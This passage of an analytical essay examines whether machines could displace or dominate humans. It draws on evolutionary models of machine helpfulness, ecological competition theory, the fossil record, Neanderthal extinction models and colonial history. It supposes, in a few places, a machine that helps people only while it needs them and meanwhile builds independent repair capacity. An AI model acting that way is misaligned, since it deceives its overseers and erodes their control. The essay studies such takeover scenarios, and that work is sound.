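In the calculations so far, human repair capacity is fixed. Lo and Zhao also consider what happens if it grows with the human population. A larger population can then restore more machines, which makes helping more valuable to the machines. More helping lets the human population grow further. The loop can also run backwards, with fewer humans leading to less helping and then to even fewer humans.

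In the main simulation, a shock has a 10 per cent chance in each cycle, the penalty for helping is 20 per cent, people are 98 per cent accurate, and the required share is 0.32. With these values in the formula, human repair capacity has to be nearly six times the machines' own before selection favours enough helping. It starts below that level, but humans multiply anyway because there are few machines. The human population has to grow large enough to provide that capacity before the growing machine population does enough damage to make it shrink.

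Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times from identical starting conditions, changing only when the shocks came. Humans won within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs, and a win in this model is permanent. In one run that humans won, five shocks in the first human generation held the machines back. Another run had only one shock in that generation, and humans lost because the machines multiplied so fast that human numbers began falling before the helpful share was high enough.

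The 52 per cent comes from values chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. It is more useful as an answer to the claim that machines will inevitably dominate, because in this model even someone who knew every starting condition exactly couldn't say which side would win. Lo and Zhao call Butler's conjecture "neither an inevitability nor an impossibility". The simulation also implies that early breakdowns can save humans by giving them time.

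### Machines that cannot repair themselves

However, Lo and Zhao prove that machines cannot drive the human population to zero if they cannot repair themselves, the human capacity to repair them disappears when humans do, and their influence has a ceiling. As humans decline, they can restore fewer machines, so each shock destroys a larger part of the machine population. The machines' influence falls, and the human population stops shrinking.

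In one simulation, people were 80 per cent accurate, which kept the helpful share at 0.20, below the 0.32 that humans needed. The machines multiplied and humans declined. Then the machines collapsed, humans recovered, and the machines began to multiply again. Fox and rabbit populations can follow a similar cycle.

This model gives Butler's idea its firmest support, but the simulated machines do more harm than good. Humans survive because the machines keep collapsing, and kindness has little to do with it. The proof also assumes that populations can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, whereas a real population of a few hundred people might die out before the machines broke down.

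The result also concerns displacement rather than rule, because the model includes the number of people but not who makes the decisions. Machines that needed a human workforce might take care to keep one, and could still rule it. A farmer who depended on horses would look after them, but he would also decide which ones to breed and when to have them shot. Being needed protects the weaker party from rule only if that party can withhold what the stronger one needs, and the people in this model never bargain or strike.

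### How the protection wears away

Machines could stop needing people by getting better at repairing themselves. Farmer and Belin describe a NASA study of aluminium-mining machines for the Moon, which would make spare parts and copies of themselves from the metal they mined. The study concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start such a factory. Nobody has built one, but its machines would need human repairers much less than any AI system does now.

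Lo and Zhao let a lineage divide resources between helping and its own repair equipment. With perfect targeting and helping that takes 10 per cent of resources, each unit spent on helping brings in ten times h_H in restoration after a shock. If the same unit would bring in more when spent on repair equipment, the helpful share that selection favours falls straight to zero, because the lineage does better by relying entirely on its own equipment for recovery. People who relied on machines' behaviour for a warning would therefore get none before the switch, and would do better to watch how many resources machines need to maintain themselves.

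A growing machine population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose humans can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, and each machine's own capacity starts at 5 per cent of what it can get from people. With perfect targeting, a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost, the favoured share is 0.15. If the number of machines doubles, each can get only half as much from people, so its own capacity rises to 10 per cent of that amount and the favoured share falls to 0.10. If the number doubles again, the share falls almost to zero. If the machines can keep growing without human help, helping disappears for good. Otherwise, shocks occasionally reduce their numbers, and helping may return.

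How serious this is depends on what kind of repair the machines need. A software patch can fix a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao assume this kind of repair in the race between the two populations. Replacement chips and electricity, however, have to be divided among the machines.

Humans may also stop checking which machines are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits when machines behave well, including those who never checked. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two inherited types. If both types benefit equally, the careful ones always do worse and eventually disappear. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock, a 10 per cent cost and machines that cannot repair themselves, more than 71 per cent of people would have to be perfectly careful to sustain any helping if the rest chose at random. When careful people get an extra private benefit, carefulness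 can spread, but only if enough people are careful to begin with.

This seems the easiest of the three problems to fix. People don't inherit carefulness about machines the way they inherit eye colour, and governments often make everyone pay for shared benefits, as they do when they use taxes to fund slaughterhouse inspections.

People can also influence machines more directly, by deciding which systems to fund and allow into use. Lo and Zhao find that such restrictions can make helping worthwhile. But if people judge machines imperfectly, restrictions can also reward those that only appear helpful. The gains can fade once the restrictions end, unless people reward helpful machines in some other way.

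People can enforce a restriction on machines only if they can manage without them for a while, like the doctors who keep practising diagnosis. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance formula to this independence too. The level of independence that selection favours among humans is the chance of a serious AI failure in one human generation, divided by the disadvantage of staying independent. If the chance of failure is one in ten and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, the level is a third. As machines become more reliable, this level falls towards zero, so people will be less able to refuse them.

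### What the model takes for granted

The danger to humans in this model comes partly from Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-serving machines harm people, which they do not derive from anything the machines do. If machines that spent everything on copying were useless but harmless, *d* would be zero and any helpful share above zero would be enough.

An economic model by Ely and Szentes (2023), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect some harm. In the model, competing firms use AI in production. As *An Economy of AI Agents* explains, the machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some are biased towards making machines, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from the rest. Ely and Szentes find that these biased machines upset any efficient arrangement, and that the only stable outcome under competition cuts human consumption to catastrophic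 levels. People suffer because the economy's resources go into machines, not because anyone attacks them. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, notes that machines might gain control of resources lawfully, by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside the market, as computer viruses do.

This makes the assumption of harm more plausible, but in the model *d* is the same for a program that uses a little spare computing power and for one that outbids a town for electricity.

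These results depend heavily on the assumption that the copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help, which is how a fifth of a lineage's machines can be helping. Copies of one program might instead all act alike, and Lo and Zhao also work out this case, in which either all of them help or none do. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost, their condition implies that people must be about 99.4 per cent accurate to sustain any helping by machines that cannot repair themselves, compared with 86 per cent when copies decide independently. Even with perfect accuracy, helping ends once the machines' own repair capacity reaches 0.6 per cent of what humans provide, instead of 20 per cent. If people meet these conditions, however, the machines help all the time, which is more than enough for humans to survive. Real systems probably lie between these extremes, because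 copies of a program receive different instructions but have the same tendencies.

Much of the analysis also assumes that machine behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human restrictions ended, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. In the first generation, machines were still helping at least 87 per cent of the time on average, although in one case selection was pushing them towards 20 per cent. Observers in that generation might well have concluded that the problem was solved, though there would have been a long time to discover the mistake.

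Finally, neither the people nor the machines in the model plan ahead. A machine that could plan might help people while it needed them and meanwhile build up its own means of repair. People who could plan might notice this and refuse to let machines run their own power stations and chip factories. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out strategic machines and complex human institutions. Their thresholds are therefore more useful as a guide to what tends to happen without planning than as a forecast of what people and machines will do.

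### A more hopeful model

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits two species, and adds governance to keep it fair. In the model, humans supply energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, and machines supply prediction, memory and physical work. The simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict.

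With moderate governance, the simulated society settled into a state that scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence and zero on an index of domination. Without governance, coexistence fell to 0.320 and domination rose to 0.452. Chakraborty also varied the starting levels of AI development and governance over a grid of 1,225 combinations. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination, and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent is a coincidence, because they repeated one starting point with random variation, whereas Chakraborty tried many starting points without randomness. The 52.5 per cent therefore depends on which starting points the grid contains. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. Low and moderate levels usually led to coexistence, and high levels to domination.

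Chakraborty also proves that a stable "coexistence equilibrium" exists under certain conditions. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proofs assume that society always moves in the direction that raises an overall coexistence score, and they count any resting point as coexistence, even one where humans are badly off. Chakraborty also takes people's willingness to govern as given, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether that willingness would last.

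The simulations are more informative about how much governance to have. Chakraborty warns against too much of it, because very strict governance held AI back and left the coexistence index at 0.352, not much better than with no governance. But that index rises with AI development as well as human wellbeing. Strict governance scored zero for domination, the same as moderate governance. Its weakness was that it recovered slowly from damage to the governance itself, taking 85 units of simulated time, compared with at most 7.4 for moderate governance.

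## What happens when one species meets a superior competitor

Hans Moravec made a forecast similar to Lo and Zhao's, but based it on real populations rather than imaginary ones. In a book passage that Joy quotes, Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which the sea once separated from North America. In his account, it was full of marsupials, the group of mammals that includes kangaroos and opossums, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. After the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials.

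Moravec expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing up prices until people could no longer afford to live. His forecast doesn't depend on the robots being hostile. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

### What the fossils show

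Moravec's example is outdated, because most of the southern mammals were not marsupials. The native hoofed animals, sloths and armadillos were placental mammals, like the northern invaders. Only the main mammalian predators and some smaller animals belonged to the marsupials' branch of the family tree.

His timing is also wrong. In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 20,000 fossil finds from the two continents and corrected for the thinner record in the south. The number of native genera (groups of closely related species) in South America fell by 52 per cent in the Pliocene, 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, but the main wave of migration began only about 2.8 million years ago. They also estimated how fast native genera died out on each continent.

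| Period | Extinctions per northern genus per million years | Extinctions per southern genus per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 11.6 to 5.3 million years ago | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2.6 to 0.126 million years ago | 0.19 | 0.18 |

If northern superiority had been the main cause, the southern natives should have gone extinct fastest when the northerners arrived in large numbers. Instead, their extinction rate fell to about the northern level. The most vulnerable genera may already have died out by then, but if so, something else had killed off many of them.

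Migrants moved north and south at similar rates, relative to the number of genera available to move. On both continents, the newcomers produced new genera faster than the natives did. The exchange was lopsided largely because fewer southern genera were left to go north. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the usual explanation, that southern mammals were less competitive, was oversimplified.

The cause of their extinction is less clear. In the Pampas of Argentina, 37 per cent of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck the region and while the climate was becoming cooler and drier. Carrillo and colleagues also think northern predators may have killed off native hoofed mammals that had never evolved defences against them. Most of the southern fossils come from the temperate south, so the tropics may have a different history.

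Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, found that the southern predators began to decline about 17 million years ago, long before northern carnivores arrived. The first arrivals, about 7 million years ago, were relatives of raccoons that ate a mixed diet. Cats, dogs and weasels came only after the native predators had died out. This weakens what seems to be the best case for Moravec, that northern cats and dogs eventually took over the native predators' way of life. The decline coincided with falling numbers of prey species, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes. These are correlations, and the predators and their prey may both have suffered from the same change in climate.

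One southern predator, *Thylacosmilus*, had long sabre teeth much like those of the northern cat *Smilodon*. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which the two lived and concluded that they probably never met. This evidence is weak because the main comparison used only 28 fossils, but it agrees with the dates.

Competition may still have played some part. Tseng, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange*, nearly doubled the number of usable fossil records from Mexico and found that northern mammals gathered there for millions of years before most could cross. They suggest that earlier waves of immigrants from Asia had toughened the northern animals, and that some southern ones may have been less able to adapt. Team member Xiaoming Wang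 still thinks the southern predators couldn't keep up with cats and dogs, according to NHM's *10-million-year-long Mammal Layover in Mexico Primed the Pump*, but this view is hard to reconcile with Tarquini's dates. Tseng and colleagues also found that a recovery between about 5 and 4 million years ago interrupted the decline of southern lineages.

Some of the natives lasted almost three million years after the continents joined. Giant ground sloths, the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon* and the long-necked *Macrauchenia* died out about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* lists humans, climate change or both as the possible causes, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell which is right. If humans were to blame, these animals had survived competition from the other continent's species before humans arrived and hunted them with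 tools.

### When two competitors can coexist

Ecologists have a principle that sounds like Moravec's claim: two species with identical ways of living cannot coexist indefinitely. But species are rarely identical in this way, and the standard model of competition, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, shows how much difference is enough. Two populations of size *N*₁ and *N*₂ change at the rates

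d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(*K*₁ − *N*₁ − *aN*₂)/*K*₁

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(*K*₂ − *N*₂ − *bN*₁)/*K*₂

Each *K* is a carrying capacity, the number of that species the environment can support when the other is absent, and each *r* is how fast a population grows when there is plenty of room. Each member of the second species uses up *a* of the first species' places, and each member of the first uses up *b* of the second's. Both species survive, whatever their starting numbers, if *aK*₂ is less than *K*₁ and *bK*₁ is less than *K*₂. That is, each species must be able to grow from a few survivors while the other is at its carrying capacity.

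Suppose two species have carrying capacities of 1,000 and 4,000. If each member of the larger population takes up 0.5 of a place that the smaller one could use, the larger population at full size takes up 2,000 places. The smaller has only 1,000, so it dies out. If each member of either population takes up only 0.2 of a place that the other could use, the larger population takes up at most 800 places and the smaller survives. Its final size satisfies *N*₁ = 1,000 − 0.2 × (4,000 − 0.2*N*₁), which simplifies to 0.96*N*₁ = 200, so *N*₁ is about 208.

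| Places each member of the larger population costs the smaller | Places each member of the smaller costs the larger | Final size of the smaller | Final size of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 606 | 3,939 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 208 | 3,958 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 if established first | 4,000 if established first |

In the second row, the weaker species loses nearly four-fifths of its numbers but survives indefinitely, outnumbered 19 to 1. In the last row, each species harms the other so much that whichever is established first keeps the other out. The condition for coexistence doesn't include either growth rate, so a species can't eliminate another just by multiplying faster.

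Moravec's claim therefore has the same weakness that Andrew found in Warwick's. It is true by definition if a "superior" competitor is one that takes more places than the other species can spare, but false in the second row if "superior" means cleverer, more efficient or more numerous.

The model is less comforting if the stronger population can raise its own carrying capacity. If the weaker population has room for 1,000 members and each member of the stronger one takes up 0.2 of a place, coexistence ends once the stronger population's capacity reaches 5,000. If each takes up only 0.001 of a place, coexistence ends at a million. A population whose capacity grows without limit will displace any neighbour if each of its members takes up a fixed amount of the neighbour's room, however small. Few animals can raise their capacity like this, but humans did it by farming, and machines that build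 power stations could do it too.

### Introduced species

People have accidentally tested Moravec's claim many times by carrying species to new places. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced species were one cause of extinction for 261 of 782 animal species (about 33 per cent) and 39 of 153 plant species (about 25 per cent). They were the most frequent cause in both groups, ahead of hunting and farming. Island species with little experience of mammalian predators or grazers were the most vulnerable, since they also could not move elsewhere.

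These figures include every kind of harm a newcomer can do, and most of the extinctions also had other causes. Nobody has a reliable count of how many were due to competition alone. But *Scientists' warning* concludes from comparisons across plants, mammals, insects and other groups that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out a native species. In 2008, the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines counted more than 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild in New Zealand, about as many as the native ones. They found that only three native plant species had died out there.

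It may be too early to count extinctions among New Zealand's native plants, which could be in the early part of a slow decline. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses mathematical models to argue that a newcomer can eventually eliminate a similar native from an area, particularly if it has escaped its natural enemies and people keep bringing in more of it. The native would first become gradually rarer over a long time. The danger is greatest when the environment is also changing in other ways.

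*Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale* reports a two-year garden experiment in which researchers grew an American cocklebur beside its Old World relative, which has almost disappeared from its native range. The Old World plants grew less and produced fewer ripe fruits than they did without the American species. This supports competition as one cause of the decline, but a garden experiment can't rule out other causes.

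Disease or predation may also look like competition. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales, partly by eating the same food, but they also carry a virus that kills red squirrels and rarely harms greys. *A Mathematical Model Supporting a Hyperpredation Effect* describes a less direct route, in which introduced American rabbits feed more predators, and those predators kill more native hares.

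The evidence about predators also has problems. Many ecologists blame foxes and cats for the loss of Australia's native mammals, mainly because the extinctions were concentrated among animals of the size these predators hunt. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* accepts this pattern as the most compelling evidence but considers the case unproven. It also points out that a well-known comparison of introduced and native predators relied heavily on four studies that had no data on predator numbers.

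These findings are mildly encouraging for humans. Moravec's robots would harm people by using up resources, which seldom drives a native species to extinction quickly. But machines might also attack people, as predators do, or spread something that harms people but not machines, as grey squirrels do with their virus.

### The Neanderthals

The closest precedent for humans meeting a rival of similar intelligence is their encounter with the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers have blamed the newcomers' better tools, wider social networks and diseases, as well as abrupt climate changes and a huge volcanic eruption in Italy. Neanderthals also partly merged with the newcomers, and people whose ancestors come from outside Africa still get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

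Some models of the Neanderthal extinction depend on modern humans being superior in some way. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to the Lotka-Volterra model. A larger population could sustain more advanced culture, which in turn supported a larger population. A small group of modern humans with a cultural lead could then displace a bigger Neanderthal population, even if the two were equally intelligent. In 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated both species moving across a changing landscape. Climate swings and interbreeding alone did not reproduce the extinction realistically, so he had to make modern humans better at getting food. This is reasonable evidence for competition, though a simulation with different assumptions about Neanderthal numbers might reproduce the extinction without it.

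Oren Kolodny and Feldman showed in 2017 that chance and migration could be enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals, even if neither species had an advantage. In their model, bands of either species sometimes die out and neighbouring bands take their place. The Neanderthals eventually lose because small groups of modern humans keep arriving from Africa, while no new Neanderthals arrive. As a simplified example, suppose a region holds 100 equally good bands and one of them is new. The chance that the newcomer's descendants eventually fill the region is 1 in 100. If a new band arrives on 300 independent occasions, the chance that the Neanderthals survive every time is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

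Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in 2019 by leaving modern humans out of their simulations. They modeled Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, including inbreeding, random variation in births and deaths, and the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population. Even without competitors, the populations ran a considerable risk of extinction. But Neanderthals had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be quite a coincidence if bad luck had wiped them out just as modern humans arrived. Competition and small numbers probably combined to cause their extinction.

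Kolodny and Feldman's model is more worrying for humans because it implies that machines could replace people without being better than them. Given time, a steady supply of machines would be enough if people had no way to take back lost positions. However, there are more than eight billion people, compared with a few thousand Neanderthals, and people can stop the supply of machines, while Neanderthals could not stop the arrival of modern humans. The model also assumes that each replacement lasts until the next chance event, but an employer who has replaced a worker with a machine can hire a person again, at least while people still know the job.

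### What machines would compete for

Machines don't eat, but they need energy, metals and space, and some need water for cooling. How much each machine reduces the resources available to people would depend on where it gets these things. A solar farm on good wheat land displaces the crop, while one in an empty desert takes almost nothing that people use. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected fully automated companies to move to cheap sites too hot, cold, dry, poisonous, deep or remote for humans, and eventually into space. In the competition model, this would bring *a* close to zero for many machines.

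Machines could also raise the human carrying capacity by growing food and purifying water, whereas northern mammals did nothing similar for marsupials. But machines would do this only if somebody directed them to. Moravec imagined machines that would extract energy and raw materials and be shaped by the physical world rather than by human tastes. He expected them to form "an entire ecology of artificial life" more varied than the existing one. Once the deserts were full, such an ecology could spread into good land.

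Humans are better evidence for Moravec's fear than the northern mammals are. People took wild animals' land for fields, pasture and towns, though they rarely wanted the animals' food and usually did not set out to exterminate them. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans make up 36 per cent of the total weight of the world's mammals, livestock 60 per cent, and all wild mammals, including whales, only 4 per cent. Ecologists usually describe this taking of land as habitat loss, but it is also competition for space with a species that keeps raising its own carrying capacity. Humans live very differently from the animals they displace, so being different is good protection only against a competitor that stays within its old limits.

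### The conditions that living things need

A machine population could also harm people without taking anything from them, by changing the air, water or temperature. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger emphasised this in their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They consider AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop. They argue that most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, because human bodies need a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and gases. An unstoppable transformation is therefore likely to be fatal unless the AI's makers take great care to prevent this.

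Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too. Machines would not choose the Earth's future at random from all possible futures, and they would start from a planet where people can live. But the argument doesn't rely only on counting, because machines that don't need breathable air would have no reason of their own to preserve it. They might even prefer less oxygen, because oxygen corrodes metal.

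Machines could make the Earth too hot for people by using more energy. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter much. If machines increased energy use by 3 per cent a year, the heat would be a hundred times greater after about 156 years. That is 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After another 78 years, the heat would be ten times greater still. Solar power would add less, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Machines also have to keep cool, so they would have some reason to stop this growth or move into space. But many computer chips work at 80°C, whereas a person cannot survive more than several hours at 35°C in fully humid air, because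 sweat no longer cools the body.

Something similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes that lived on sunlight filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. The oxygen was a waste product, not a resource the microbes and their victims were competing for. Some organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still survive in mud and in animals' guts. People would find it harder to live in such refuges because they need farms as well as air, but they could build sealed shelters if they had enough energy and warning.

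### Species that depend on people

The effect on other species would depend on what the machines did to the Earth's surface. If they displaced humans but lived mostly in deserts or in space, many wild animals would probably be better off. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and machines would not need farms. After people left the area around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, wolves became several times more common there than in nearby nature reserves, despite the radiation. Cows, chickens and wheat would do much worse, since they are so numerous only because people eat them.

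If the machines covered the land or overheated it, wild species would suffer along with people, and probably sooner, because they can't build shelters or buy food. Some would also lose the protection they now get from humans. Microbes deep underground would hardly be affected.

Unlike the northern mammals, machines that plan could choose to spare the species they displaced, as humans sometimes do. Mountain gorillas increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, after people guarded them from poachers, treated their injuries and kept farmers out of their forests. This benevolent guardianship has worked so far. But people also let the passenger pigeon die out, although it was once among the most numerous birds in the world, so being able to spare a species does not guarantee that anyone will. The gorillas did nothing to obtain their protection and could not stop people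 from withdrawing it.

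## Protective measures taken by weaker peoples

People can do more than gorillas can to protect themselves from a stronger party. They have closed ports, signed treaties, won court cases, bought rifles and trained special soldiers, but many still came under someone else's rule. Those who think machine domination is inevitable can cite these defeats as evidence that precautions only delay it. The defeats of the Aztecs and Incas are poor evidence for this, because both peoples had little warning of what Cortés and Pizarro would do. Peoples who knew about a danger for decades and prepared for it are a fairer test.

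### Isolation in Japan

By the 1630s Japan had been dealing with European traders and missionaries for almost a century. Its military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, then forbade Japanese to travel abroad (1635), expelled the Portuguese (1639) and cruelly punished Christian worship. In *Black Ships & Samurai*, the historian John Dower (2008) thinks the shoguns had good reason to fear that the Europeans might attack and that converts might be more loyal to Christ than to their feudal lords. The shoguns also had rivals at home. Most converts lived on the southern island of Kyushu, among lords who had fought the Tokugawa in 1600 and stood to gain from foreign trade.

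Japan never closed completely. Arano's *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan* describes four "portals" through which it kept up trade and diplomacy. The Dutch and Chinese traded at Nagasaki, and three border lords dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa) and the Ainu people of the north. China and Korea controlled foreign contact in similar ways. The shogunate chose who came in and on what terms, which is easier to sustain than total isolation.

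The policy lasted for more than two centuries, partly because few outsiders tried hard to break it. In 1837 Japanese guns drove off an unarmed American merchant ship. In 1846 an American commodore with two warships left when officials told him to. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and refused to leave until he had delivered his demands. He came back the next March with nine ships, more than 100 guns and nearly 1,800 men, and Japan signed a treaty that opened two ports.

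The Dutch had told the shogunate that Perry was coming. A few scholars had followed Western science through Dutch books, and a fisherman who had lived among Americans for years had described their steam engines to officials. But as Dower points out, Japan's warriors had not fought a war for almost two and a half centuries and lacked the guns to resist. Isolation had kept Japan at peace, so it had little reason to improve its weapons, while European states kept fighting one another and then industrialised. Steam had also cut the voyage from California to 18 days, and American whalers wanted harbours, so outsiders now had the means and a motive to force their way in.

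### Law and treaties: the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee Nation, whose lands included much of northern Georgia, relied on treaties, signed from 1785 onward, in which the United States promised to protect Cherokee land. The United States kept its word for some decades, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)*. But in 1802, as Levy notes in *Cherokee Indian Cases*, it also promised Georgia that it would end Cherokee claims to land there. It could not keep both promises, and Cherokees, unlike Georgians, could not vote in federal elections.

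Many Americans said that Indians were too savage to live beside white people. The Cherokees answered this claim by example. *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (Crepelle, 2025) reports that they had a European-style farming economy by the early 1800s and a literacy rate three times that of their white neighbours. In 1827 they adopted a Western-style constitution. This infuriated Georgia because having farms and their own government showed that the Cherokees intended to stay. In 1829, after gold was discovered on Cherokee land, Georgia claimed jurisdiction over the Nation.

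The Cherokees went to court, but the US Supreme Court dismissed their first case in 1831 for lack of jurisdiction. The second case began when Georgia imprisoned two missionaries for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In 1832 the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on that land and ordered the state to release the missionaries. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. He probably never made the famous remark that the chief justice should enforce his own decision, but the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* quotes him telling a general that the decision had "fell still born". Scholars still argue about how much Jackson was to blame, because the Court had adjourned before it could respond to Georgia's refusal.

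For a few months it looked as if Jackson might have to defend the Court anyway. South Carolina was threatening to nullify federal tariffs, and he could hardly insist that it obey federal law while Georgia defied it. According to Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*, his allies therefore arranged a compromise in which Georgia repealed the law it had used against the missionaries, and the missionaries accepted a pardon. This ended the dispute over the prisoners without protecting the Cherokees.

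In 1835 a few hundred of the more than 17,000 Cherokees signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land in the east, against the wishes of the Nation's elected leaders. One signer, Elias Boudinot, believed that removal was inevitable. His belief helped make it happen, since the treaty gave the government a legal basis for removal that it had lacked. The army arrived in 1838. By the Cherokee Nation's account, some 4,000 people, about a quarter of those forced out, died in camps or on the journey west.

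The treaties held for about half a century. They failed because only the federal government could enforce them, and by the 1830s it wanted the Cherokees to leave. The 1832 court ruling came too late to save the land in Georgia. The survivors adopted a new constitution in 1839, and American courts still cite the ruling when they uphold tribal self-government.

### Recognition by other powers: Hawaii

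The kings of Hawaii tried to avoid depending on any single country. In 1842 Kamehameha III sent envoys to Washington, London and Paris to ask for recognition. A British naval captain seized the islands while the envoys were away, but his admiral gave them back five months later. In November 1843 Britain and France recognised Hawaii as independent and promised each other never to take it. The United States had already said it would object if another power took the islands, but it did not rule out taking them itself.

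Recognition protected the kingdom from Britain and France, the two countries that had made the promise, and neither tried to annex it again. The kingdom sent diplomats abroad and signed treaties as an equal. The remaining danger came from planters and businessmen already living there, many of them of American descent, who had grown rich by selling sugar to the United States. In 1887 they used an armed militia to force King Kalakaua to accept a constitution that took away much of his power and denied many Hawaiians the vote. When Queen Liliuokalani tried to replace that constitution in January 1893, a committee of them declared the monarchy over. The American minister landed about 160 sailors and marines, and the queen yielded to avoid bloodshed.

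She surrendered to the United States instead of the committee and asked Washington to restore her, as the British admiral had restored her predecessor. President Grover Cleveland's investigator blamed the American minister, and Cleveland agreed that the overthrow was wrong, but the new government refused to step down and he would not use force against it. In 1897 more than 21,000 Hawaiians, about half of the native population, signed petitions against annexation. The treaty of annexation then failed in the Senate. In 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed the islands by a resolution that needed only a simple majority.

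Recognition may have helped other countries more than it helped Hawaii. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Tanisha Fazal (2022) writes that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted embassies and consulates. For instance, the British signed treaties with the Indian states of Sindh and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and later conquered both. This doesn't prove that embassies protected anyone, because an empire had less reason to open one in a country it expected to take over.

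### Weapons and methods: Ethiopia, Japan, Siam and Punjab

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought rifles and cannon from several European countries, including Italy, which hoped to make him its client. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text made Ethiopia a protectorate, but the Amharic text only allowed him to use Italian diplomats. Menelik renounced the treaty and Italy invaded. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated some 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. The historian Raymond Jonas stresses that Menelik organised the campaign well and persuaded regional rulers who might have fought him to join it. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

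The victory protected Ethiopia for about forty years. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and Ethiopia had not kept up. Ethiopia had joined the League of Nations by then, but the League imposed only weak sanctions on Italy. The Italians took the capital in 1936 and held the country until British and Ethiopian forces drove them out in 1941.

Japan did much more than buy weapons. The treaties of the 1850s had limited its power to set tariffs and to try foreigners in its own courts. Foreign trade also disrupted its currency, and Columbia University's *Commodore Perry and Japan (1853-1854)* explains that this led some samurai to demand new leaders. The shogunate fell in 1868. The new government, acting in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the feudal domains, conscripted an army and sent many of its senior members abroad for more than a year to study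 Western countries. It hired thousands of foreign experts and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had regained the last of the rights it had signed away.

These methods protected Japan but not its neighbours, and Japan annexed Korea in 1910. They also didn't protect Japan from the consequences of its own ambitions. It attacked the United States, a much stronger power, in 1941, and American forces occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952.

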